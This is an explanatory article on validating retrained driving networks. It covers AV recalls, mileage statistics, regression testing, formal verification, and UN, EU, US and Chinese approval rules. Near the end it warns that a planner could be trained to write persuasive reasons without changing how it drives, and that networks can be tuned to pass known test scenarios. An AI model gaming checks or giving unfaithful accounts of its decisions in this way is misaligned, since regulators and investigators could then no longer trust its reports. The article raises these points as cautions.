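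Cruise states that its test results indicated the issue would not recur, and Waymo says it rigorously tested and validated its fix. Neither company reports how many scenes it tested, what counted as passing, or whether the new version did worse elsewhere. Cruise also simulated similar encounters and found that the collision depended on a rare combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed. This helps to estimate how dangerous the old software was, but it is not evidence about the new version.

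### A confident prediction and a stopped school bus

Two recalls in 2025 also involved prediction. On April 8 of that year, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how a Zoox vehicle travelling at over 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" when another vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped. The Zoox vehicle could predict that the other vehicle would continue into its lane, and plan its path accordingly. If Zoox's predictor outputs several weighted paths, as Wayformer does, minADE could miss this fault because it does not use the weights.

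Zoox gave the most detailed account of its testing. It stopped all driverless operation after the crash. Two days later, after simulation and analysis had confirmed that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, it resumed on slower routes. On April 11 it confirmed the root cause and began testing an update in simulation and in test cars with human drivers. The update passed the company's safety clearance on April 15, and all 270 vehicles had it by April 17. Zoox does not report how many scenes or miles the testing covered or whether it retrained a network.

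The other recall, by Waymo, is the clearest case of an update making driving worse. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes misidentified a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The fault lay in how the new predictions affected an older part of the software, so the new predictor may still have been more accurate on average than the old one.

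Waymo updated the 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update.

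That count alone doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the faulty version was in wide use for only two months and the updated one has been on the road for a year. Even if the update had cut the monthly rate by three-quarters, the nine or so school months since would have produced slightly more incidents than the two months before it. But Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If nearly all the later incidents happened before then, about four months with the update produced more incidents than the two months without it, so the monthly rate initially fell by less than half.

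Some of the later incidents also had other causes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents independently of NHTSA.)

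| Recall | Vehicles | Start of affected software | First known event | Update began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | January 12, 2023 | March 23, 2023 | March 25, 2023 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | March 17, 2022 | December 11, 2023 | December 20, 2023 |
| Zoox, car in driveway | 270 | August 1, 2024 | April 8, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| Waymo, school bus | 3,067 | August 20, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | November 5, 2025 |

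In all four cases, the software had passed the company's tests and had been on the road for 1 to 21 months before the first known event.

Other recent recalls involved Zoox vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily and Waymo cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the vehicles failing to recognise the zones and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All the vehicles had new software by June 29. In November, however, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could still enter closed freeway lanes, and it suspended freeway driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

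### Three hundred million miles for one version

The most direct way to validate new software would be to drive it until its safety record speaks for itself, but this takes far too long. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, each independent of the others. The probability of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. To rule out a rate of $r$ or more with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05:

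$$e^{-rm}\le 0.05\quad\text{so}\quad m\ge\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the death rate on American roads, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is $2.996/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death.

A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance of having none is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

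According to Carscoops, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA began investigating the school-bus incidents in October 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. Waymo began replacing its August 2025 release after 11 weeks, when it could have covered at most 22 million miles. A larger fleet would finish sooner but expose more people to any fault in the meantime.

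Validating a fix for less serious events takes fewer miles, but still too many for a quick repair. By February 2024, Waymo had driven over 10 million driverless miles and reported one encounter like the one in Phoenix. To show by driving alone that the updated version had such encounters less than once per 10 million miles, Waymo would have had to drive it 30 million miles without one, three times the company's total. Waymo began installing the update nine days after the Phoenix encounter.

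The two Phoenix collisions also show that when failures come in clusters, the formula can underestimate how far a fleet has to drive to gather a given amount of evidence. The formula assumes that crashes are independent, but a single tow truck caused both collisions within minutes of each other.

### Do the old version's miles count?

The calculation applies to one version of the software. If every update reset the mileage count to zero, no company could ever finish it. But counting all the miles driven on earlier versions would mean assuming that the update made nothing worse, which is what the company has to show.

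Old miles can count for something if we split the new version's failures into two groups. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the old version's failure rate, and let $q$ be the rate at which the new version fails in situations the old one would have handled. Every failure of the new version is either in a situation where the old one would have failed too or in one where it would not, so

$$r_{\text{new}}\le r_{\text{old}}+q$$

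The old miles limit $r_{\text{old}}$ but give no information about $q$. For a change to the route display, $q$ should be close to zero, so nearly all the old evidence still applies. For a retrained predictor, $q$ may be large. The two copies of Pluto that Li, Liu and colleagues compared crashed about equally often, but 20 of the second copy's 43 crashes were in scenes that the first handled safely.

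An engineer therefore needs to estimate $q$ without driving hundreds of millions of miles. The usual methods compare the two versions on the same scenes.

### Replaying recorded drives

The least expensive way to compare new software with the old version is to run it on recorded sensor data and look for moments when its predictions or plans differ. This can cover millions of miles without putting anyone at risk. Where the two versions behave the same way, the old version's driving record remains good evidence about the new one, so engineers can concentrate on the differences.

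However, a replay is an open-loop test. If the new version would have braked a second earlier than the old one, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened, and the cars behind do not react to the braking. The recorded speed also reflects the old version's decisions, much as NAVSIM's ego status reflects a human driver's. The new version could therefore appear to respond to a hazard when it is only continuing a slowdown that the old version began.

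Recordings also contain only situations the fleet has already encountered. A replay of Cruise's bus encounter could test whether a new predictor correctly predicts that the bus will slow, but before March 2023 Cruise may not have had any recording in which a bus's rear section blocked the view of its front section and the bus then braked.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of scenes that every new version has to pass. After a crash, engineers add the scene and variations of it, so that a later update cannot bring the fault back unnoticed. If the new version passes $n$ variations drawn at random from a family of scenes, the formula above gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on its failure rate in that family. For instance, passing 300 random variations of the bus encounter would give an upper limit of about 1% for that kind of encounter, but no limit for encounters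 with tow trucks.

It also no longer holds once engineers have tuned the software to pass those variations. A network can learn to pass the test scenes without getting better at the problem they represent, so some variations have to stay hidden from the engineers making the fix.

Deciding what counts as passing is also difficult. A rule that no scene may get worse would block nearly every retrained network. The planner in *DriveAnchor* improved overall but failed hundreds of test cases it had passed before, and even the best of PAD's data selections worsened more than a tenth of scenes. Companies therefore have to weigh regressions by severity. An average score across the suite could improve because many stops became slightly smoother, even if the new software caused a collision that the old software avoided.

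A suite that tested only Waymo's predictor, by comparing its outputs with what other agents did next, could have shown an improvement and still missed the fault behind the school-bus recall. To catch that fault, the suite would have had to run the whole driving software on a scene with a stopped school bus, for long enough that the car might start moving again.

### Simulation

In simulation, engineers can run the new version in closed loop and vary a scene beyond what was recorded. For the bus, they could change the car's speed, the gap and the moment of braking, and count how many combinations end in a collision under each version of the software. Running both versions on identical scenes gives a direct estimate of $q$ for that kind of encounter.

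To turn this into a rate per mile, an engineer also has to know how often each combination occurs in traffic. This frequency is hardest to estimate for rare combinations, and an error in it directly affects the result. If an encounter happens ten times as often as she assumed, it will cause ten times as many crashes as she predicted.

The simulator can also model sensor responses or other drivers' reactions incorrectly. Zoox relied partly on simulations of driving below 40 mph when it decided to resume driving on slower routes before fixing the software. This was sensible because braking distances are shorter at low speed and the company could check individual results against physics. Using simulated traffic to show that a new predictor correctly predicts other drivers' intentions is riskier, because simulated drivers may be easier to predict than real ones.

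Above all, engineers have to think of a scene before they can simulate it. They can simulate thousands of positions for a towed pickup, but only after deciding to include pickups towed backwards at an angle.

### Reusing a mathematical proof

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within safe limits for every input in a given set, not just for a sample of them. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and changing the network's parameters invalidates them. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which an engineer can reuse most of an old proof and recheck only a small part of the network.

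One approach reuses the ranges that the old proof established for the values passed between layers. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 1, a first layer $h=w_1x$ and an output $y=w_2h$, where $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0.5$. The output is safe if it does not exceed 1.2. The old proof first shows that $h$ always lies between 0 and 2.2, then that any $h$ in this range gives an output of at most 1.1.

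If further training changes $w_1$ to 2.1, then $h$ is at most 2.1, which is inside the old range, so the second step still holds and doesn't need to be repeated. If $w_1$ becomes 2.3, $h$ can leave the range and the old proof no longer applies. The network is still safe, since $y$ never exceeds 1.15, but showing this requires a new proof. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so a failed check doesn't mean that the new network is unsafe.

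Another approach deals with new inputs rather than new parameters. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If every new input is within distance $d$ of one that the old proof covered, the output can move at most $Ld$ beyond its old range. With $L=5$ and $d=0.02$, that is 0.1, so an old upper bound of 1.1 becomes 1.2, which is still just within the safe limit. For large networks, the provable values of $L$ are often so high that the resulting bound is useless.

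Cheng and Yan tried their methods on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network uses a camera image to pick the next point to drive towards. The methods suit small adjustments to an existing network. They are unlikely to help if a company retrains the network from new random values, because there is no reason for the new units' activity to stay within the old ranges.

A proof also needs a precise definition of safe behaviour. An engineer can easily require a steering point to stay within a lane, but it is much harder to define the set of all camera images in which a partly hidden bus is about to slow. A proof about a predictor alone does not cover the software that uses its predictions. Even if Waymo's new predictor had stayed within all its limits, the car could still have driven past the school bus.

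## What safety standards and regulators ask of a trained network

After testing a new version of its driving software, a company has to decide whether the results are good enough, and in many countries a public authority has to agree. Standards give both a common method for making that decision. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and similar bodies write the standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Regulations determine whether the company may sell or operate the car.

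### Faults, hazards without a fault, and AI

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software, such as a memory error that changes one of a predictor's parameters so that the car fails to brake. Under the standard, engineers break a safety goal down into requirements for each component, then trace every requirement to the part that implements it and to a test. This process works poorly for a trained network, because nobody can point to the parameters that implement a requirement such as "expect some cars to go straight on from the right-turn lane".

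ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. When the Cruise car hit the bus, its software was apparently working as designed, but the design relied on an assumption that was wrong in that situation. A predictor that gives a right turn a probability of 0.98 just before the other car goes straight has the same kind of shortcoming. Engineers following the standard look for conditions that trigger such failures, including conditions they don't yet know about. Attribution can help them do this. If it shows that a predictor relies on the turn signal, for example, they will know to test it on drivers who forget to signal.

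ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and so applies directly to trained networks. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. A UN working group on vehicle AI is using it to help compile a catalogue of risks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, describes an April 2026 draft that lists 23 risks, with relevant guidance for each from ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks. The risks include black-box behaviour, data poisoning, insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, which means that conditions on the road differ from those in the training data. Requiring manufacturers to manage black-box behaviour as a risk is less strict than requiring them to explain every decision. They could also manage it with a separate check on the network's output, like the onboard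 layer that Waymo describes.

UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no pass mark for driving, so the developer has to propose measures of safety and defend them. A safety case that depends on a trained predictor has an obvious gap unless the developer justifies the training data and shows which evidence still applies after retraining.

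According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the UN working group was proposed on the grounds that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The source also reports that the group began work in 2025 and has until June 2027 to submit its formal document.

### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan, and a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States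 and China. Under the 1998 agreement, countries don't have to recognize each other's approvals, and each decides whether to write the regulation into its own law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on July 30, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

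The rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two main instruments, a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks). The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on these instruments and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

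In the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the subjects the draft covers, which do not include training data or explanations of individual decisions. A manufacturer can include both in its safety case, and an authority reviewing the case can ask about them. The cars must also store safety-relevant data, UN News (2026) reports, so an investigator will have a record of what the car did, though it may not show why.

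The comparison with a human driver is also flexible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that treats the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company could compare crash rates while another compares reaction times in simulated emergencies, and an authority would have to judge two different arguments for the same claim.

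### When retraining requires a new assessment

The World Forum's 2024 guidance is that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). According to another UN paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, networks in regulated safety systems do not learn while the car is in use, and retraining creates a new version of the system. That version needs fresh validation and assessment, and a controlled release under the UN regulation on software updates.

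It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change. The two copies of Pluto that differed only in their random seed crashed about equally often, but often in different scenes. The second copy would have counted as equivalent under a threshold based on the number of crashes, but would have needed a full assessment under one based on new failures, even though nobody had changed the design or the data. The drafters of the UN rules have left "system updates and thresholds" for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

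### The European Union, the United States and China

The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Their recitals, published on EUR-Lex, call for a safety management system and for criteria to judge whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and to assess validation results, especially from simulation. Manufacturers must also report specified data from cars in use. The EU will probably add the UN regulation to this system soon after the regulation is adopted, according to Inside Global Tech.

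The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, mostly leaves cars to these vehicle rules. Its requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data, do not apply to cars directly, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Act may therefore lead to explicit requirements on training data later, but manufacturers currently seek approval under the type-approval rules.

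The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. Because the United States voted for the global technical regulation, it must consider adopting some or all of it, but it can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for the guidance, which include safety cases, validation and monitoring but not the explanation of decisions. A company that retrains its network needs no new federal assessment, so federal oversight consists largely of investigations and recalls after something has gone wrong.

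China's first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their operating area. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), approval combines an assessment of the company's safety procedures, a review of its safety documents, and confirmatory tests by third-party organisations. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the standard goes beyond the UN rules by specifying uniform test scenarios. This makes it easier to compare cars, but manufacturers that know the scenarios in advance can train their networks to pass them.

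In November 2026, a Chinese standards committee published six draft guides on AI in vehicles, including one on developing end-to-end models and another on testing systems that use them. The drafts are not mandatory, and the comment period closes on December 10. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists the drafts, but its author compiled it with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

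The table summarises the four sets of rules. "Not listed" means that official or press outlines of the rules do not include the subject.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Explanations of single decisions | Evidence about training data | New assessment after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Not listed | Possible within the safety case | Expected for significant changes |
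| EU type approval | In force | Not listed | Possible within the safety concept | Expected for significant changes |
| US federal rules | No binding rule | None | None | None |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Applies from July 2027 | Not listed | Possible within the safety documents | Company procedures must cover cars after release |

### Safety arguments for networks since 2018

Researchers were building safety arguments for driving networks well before regulators required them. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a set of software tools organised around a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. The top goal is that the network functions correctly. The goals below it cover data preparation, training, testing and operation, and each tool supplies evidence for one of them. One of the training goals is to understand the network's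 decisions. For object detectors, the evidence includes a measure of how much the output changes when parts of the image are covered.

The data tool measures how many combinations of conditions the recordings contain. In the paper's example, five categories (weather, time of day, lane, road curvature and road surface) give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, and six photographs of a German motorway cover 8.3% of them. With 40 two-way categories there would be about a trillion combinations, far too many to record, so the tool also counts pairs of conditions, such as night and a wet road. The same six photographs cover 32 of the 57 possible pairs. The tool then recommends the most useful next recording, a cloudy night in the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend, which would add seven more pairs.

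Counting pairs would have exposed the problem in the lane-and-signal example, where every car in the right-turn lane was signalling and no other car was. Two of the four pairs of lane and signal are missing from those recordings, and adding them would force the network to separate the two cues. But one recording is enough to count a pair as covered, and a single exception among thousands of examples has little effect on the average loss. An engineer also has to think of the categories before their pairs can be counted.

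Another tool searches for inputs that produce a forbidden output. Cheng and colleagues used it on a network that chooses which of up to ten detected vehicles the car should follow. If the camera has detected only eight, the network must never choose the ninth or tenth. Formal verification suits this case well because engineers can state the error exactly. A further tool runs during operation. It compares the network's pattern of active units with patterns recorded in training and raises a warning if the current pattern is unfamiliar. Engineers would have to record those patterns again after retraining the network.

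Audi used a proprietary version of the toolkit on a Level 3 system for motorway driving. The paper gives no results from that work, so it shows that a manufacturer found the method usable, but not that the method made the car safer.

### How far one input must change

The University of York publishes practical guidance on assuring autonomous systems. An entry by Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, presents a method from SAFESCAD, a project on cars that share control with a human driver. Their example is a network that predicts whether the driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. If the network predicted a fast reaction but the driver reacted slowly, the car might hand over control too late.

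The method measures sensitivity as the smallest change to a single input that alters the prediction. For input $i$ of a case $x$, this is

$$\delta_i(x)=\min\{\,|d| : f(x+d\,e_i)\neq f(x)\,\}$$

where $e_i$ is a change of one unit in input $i$ and none in the others. A verification program called Marabou can search for such a change or prove that none exists below a given size. A small $\delta_i$ means that the prediction is highly sensitive to that input.

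Suppose a simplified predictor expects an oncoming car to turn right as long as

$$g=3-0.2v-d$$

is positive, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $d$ its distance in metres from the centre of the right-turn lane. For a car with $v=10$ and $d=0.5$, $g$ is 0.5. The prediction changes if the speed rises by 2.5 m/s or the distance by 0.5 m. Slowing down never changes it, which is why Grese and Pasareanu also suggest testing increases and decreases separately.

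Testing one input at a time can still miss changes that alter the prediction only in combination. In this example, neither a rise of 1.5 m/s nor a shift of 0.3 m changes the prediction alone, but together they lower $g$ by 0.6 and change it. Marabou can also test changes to all the inputs at once, to check what the guidance calls local robustness. This finds such combinations but doesn't show which input mattered.

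A proven value of $\delta_i$ is more informative than a gradient because it covers a whole range of values, not just tiny changes. But it does not show whether the network's sensitivity is appropriate. For example, a car halfway out of the right-turn lane should be close to the point where the prediction changes. Engineers would also have to decide what counts as a change before applying the method to a trajectory predictor, which outputs weighted paths instead of labels. They could, for instance, count the weight on going straight falling below 0.05.

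Each proof covers only inputs close to one particular input. To cover more inputs, Grese and Pasareanu recommend grouping similar training examples that have the same label, then verifying a region around the centre of each group. A car could check whether its current input lies within a verified region and drive more cautiously if it does not. The proof guarantees that the network gives the same answer throughout the region, but that answer could still be wrong for a case that resembles none of the examples. The guidance also suggests retraining the network on the counterexamples that the tool finds. This may well improve the network, but the new version needs its own proofs.

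### A short safety argument for a retrained predictor

Suppose a company wants to replace version A of its trajectory predictor with version B, retrained on new recordings. It claims that version B does not make collisions more likely at unprotected left turns in one city. This claim depends on at least four others, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
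| The recordings include enough cars that go straight on from a right-turn lane | Coverage of pairs of lane, signal, speed and manoeuvre; training-data attribution to find the recordings on which the prediction depends | Nobody can check categories that nobody listed, and influence estimates are least reliable for unusual recordings |
| Version B relies on sound cues | Tests that change the oncoming car's lane, speed and signal, alone and in pairs, and delete parked cars | A prediction can change for the right cue and still be wrong |
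| The result does not depend on a lucky training run | The same tests on five copies trained with different seeds | Five passes are too few to rule out frequent failures |
| Version B causes no serious new failures | Versions A and B in closed loop, with the rest of the driving software, on 300 variations hidden from the developers | The simulator may be wrong, and the result covers only this kind of encounter |

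The gap in the third row is large. If a share $p$ of all possible copies would fail the tests, five copies all pass with probability $(1-p)^5$. This falls to 5% only when $p$ reaches 0.45, so almost half of all copies could still fail even if all five pass. This does not undermine the second row, because the company can test version B itself. The extra copies also help the company see whether the next round of retraining could easily reverse the result, as it could if some copies rely on the signal and others on the lane.

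The argument in the fourth row is also weaker than it looks. Passing 300 random variations is evidence that the network fails in at most about 1% of such encounters. If each of 3,000 cars had one such encounter a week, that rate would mean 30 failures a week. Showing that the fleet would fail at most once a year would take about 468,000 variations without a failure (three times the 156,000 encounters in a year). A company can run that many in simulation, but the argument then depends almost entirely on how realistic the simulator is.

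Attribution helps the engineers decide which situations to test. For example, if the second row shows that version B is sensitive to the turn signal, the simulated encounters should include many drivers who forget to signal. Attribution does not give a failure rate for any of these rows.

After release, the company can compare the predictor's probabilities with what other cars do. If the predictor gave each of 1,000 oncoming cars a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 of going straight on, about 10 to 50 of them should do so. If 80 do, the predictor is overconfident and the company has to reconsider its claim. This check needs no access to the network's internals, and it fits the monitoring that the UN rules will require.

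### Should approval depend on interpretability?

Supporters of an explanation requirement often start from the aftermath of a crash. In *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, presented at an International Telecommunication Union symposium, Balcombe (2023) pairs explainability with predictability in answering how safe is safe enough. In his example, a self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. If nobody else saw the crash, the car has the only detailed record of it, and her family would want to know whether it had detected her and why it did not stop.

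Japan raised similar concerns about end-to-end systems in an October 2026 paper for the group that maintains the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that these concerns included limited visibility into decisions, problems with reproducing them, and difficulty in finding the root cause of accidents. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then discuss possible requirements, but it did not call for mandatory explanations. Any change is probably some years away, since seven parties, including the US, China and the EU, have proposed January 2029 as the deadline for the last draft amendments.

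There is also a case for requiring explanations before approval. Measured performance can mislead, as it did when planners that used no camera input scored well on nuScenes. A company cannot drive each new version for the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure its fatal crash rate, so regulators have to rely on other evidence about how the software will behave in rare situations.

Those who think performance is enough can reply that better performance tests also exposed the nuScenes problem. Planners given no information about the traffic did badly in closed-loop tests, which did not require anyone to interpret the planners. Companies can also measure warning signs that are more common than crashes. The European Commission described such indicators to the same UN group in October 2026. In recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle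 ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance. A very short distance is part of what happens in many crashes, which limits the usefulness of this result. An authority needs indicators that predict a fleet's later crash rate, which is harder than separating crashes from normal driving.

A licensing examiner can infer a great deal from a half-hour test without looking inside the learner's brain, because people share much the same perception and common sense. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat. Authorities can't assume this about a network, which may have learned a shortcut that no person would use. They therefore have good reason to demand more evidence for a network than for a learner, but that evidence need not be an explanation.

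The main practical objection to requiring explanations is that they can be wrong. Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned, and the direction Alpamayo-1.5 gave in writing matched its path no more often than chance. If approval depended on a readable reason for each decision, a company could meet the requirement by training its planner to write better reasons without changing how it drives. An authority that took those reasons as evidence of safety would be worse off than one that had only the driving record.

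A strict transparency requirement could also keep a safer but less transparent system off the road. There is little evidence on how much safety would be lost. Inserting one autoencoder into GTRS lowered its benchmark score, but inserting a larger one raised it, so transparency does not always reduce performance. For now, the UN rules do not require a choice between the two. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they do not prescribe a single performance metric and leave the manufacturer to argue its case.

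An authority could give both sides much of what they want by requiring experiments instead of explanations. Before approval, it could specify changes to a scene that must affect the car's path, such as adding a stopped vehicle in the lane, and others that must not, such as removing a parked car from a side street. The manufacturer would have to show the results for the exact version it plans to release. A convincing explanation generated by the planner would not affect the results, and the authority would not need to understand the planner's parameters.

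For crashes, the authority could require companies to keep everything needed to rerun the car's decision, and to rerun it with one thing changed when an investigator asks. This would address Japan's concerns about reproducibility and root causes. Current rules cover only part of this. The UN rules require data storage, and guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, issued in September 2026, lets courts demand true and complete event records from manufacturers and operators. Those records can show that the car detected Molly and did not brake. An investigator also needs the network to find out whether the car would have braked if she had been walking more slowly.
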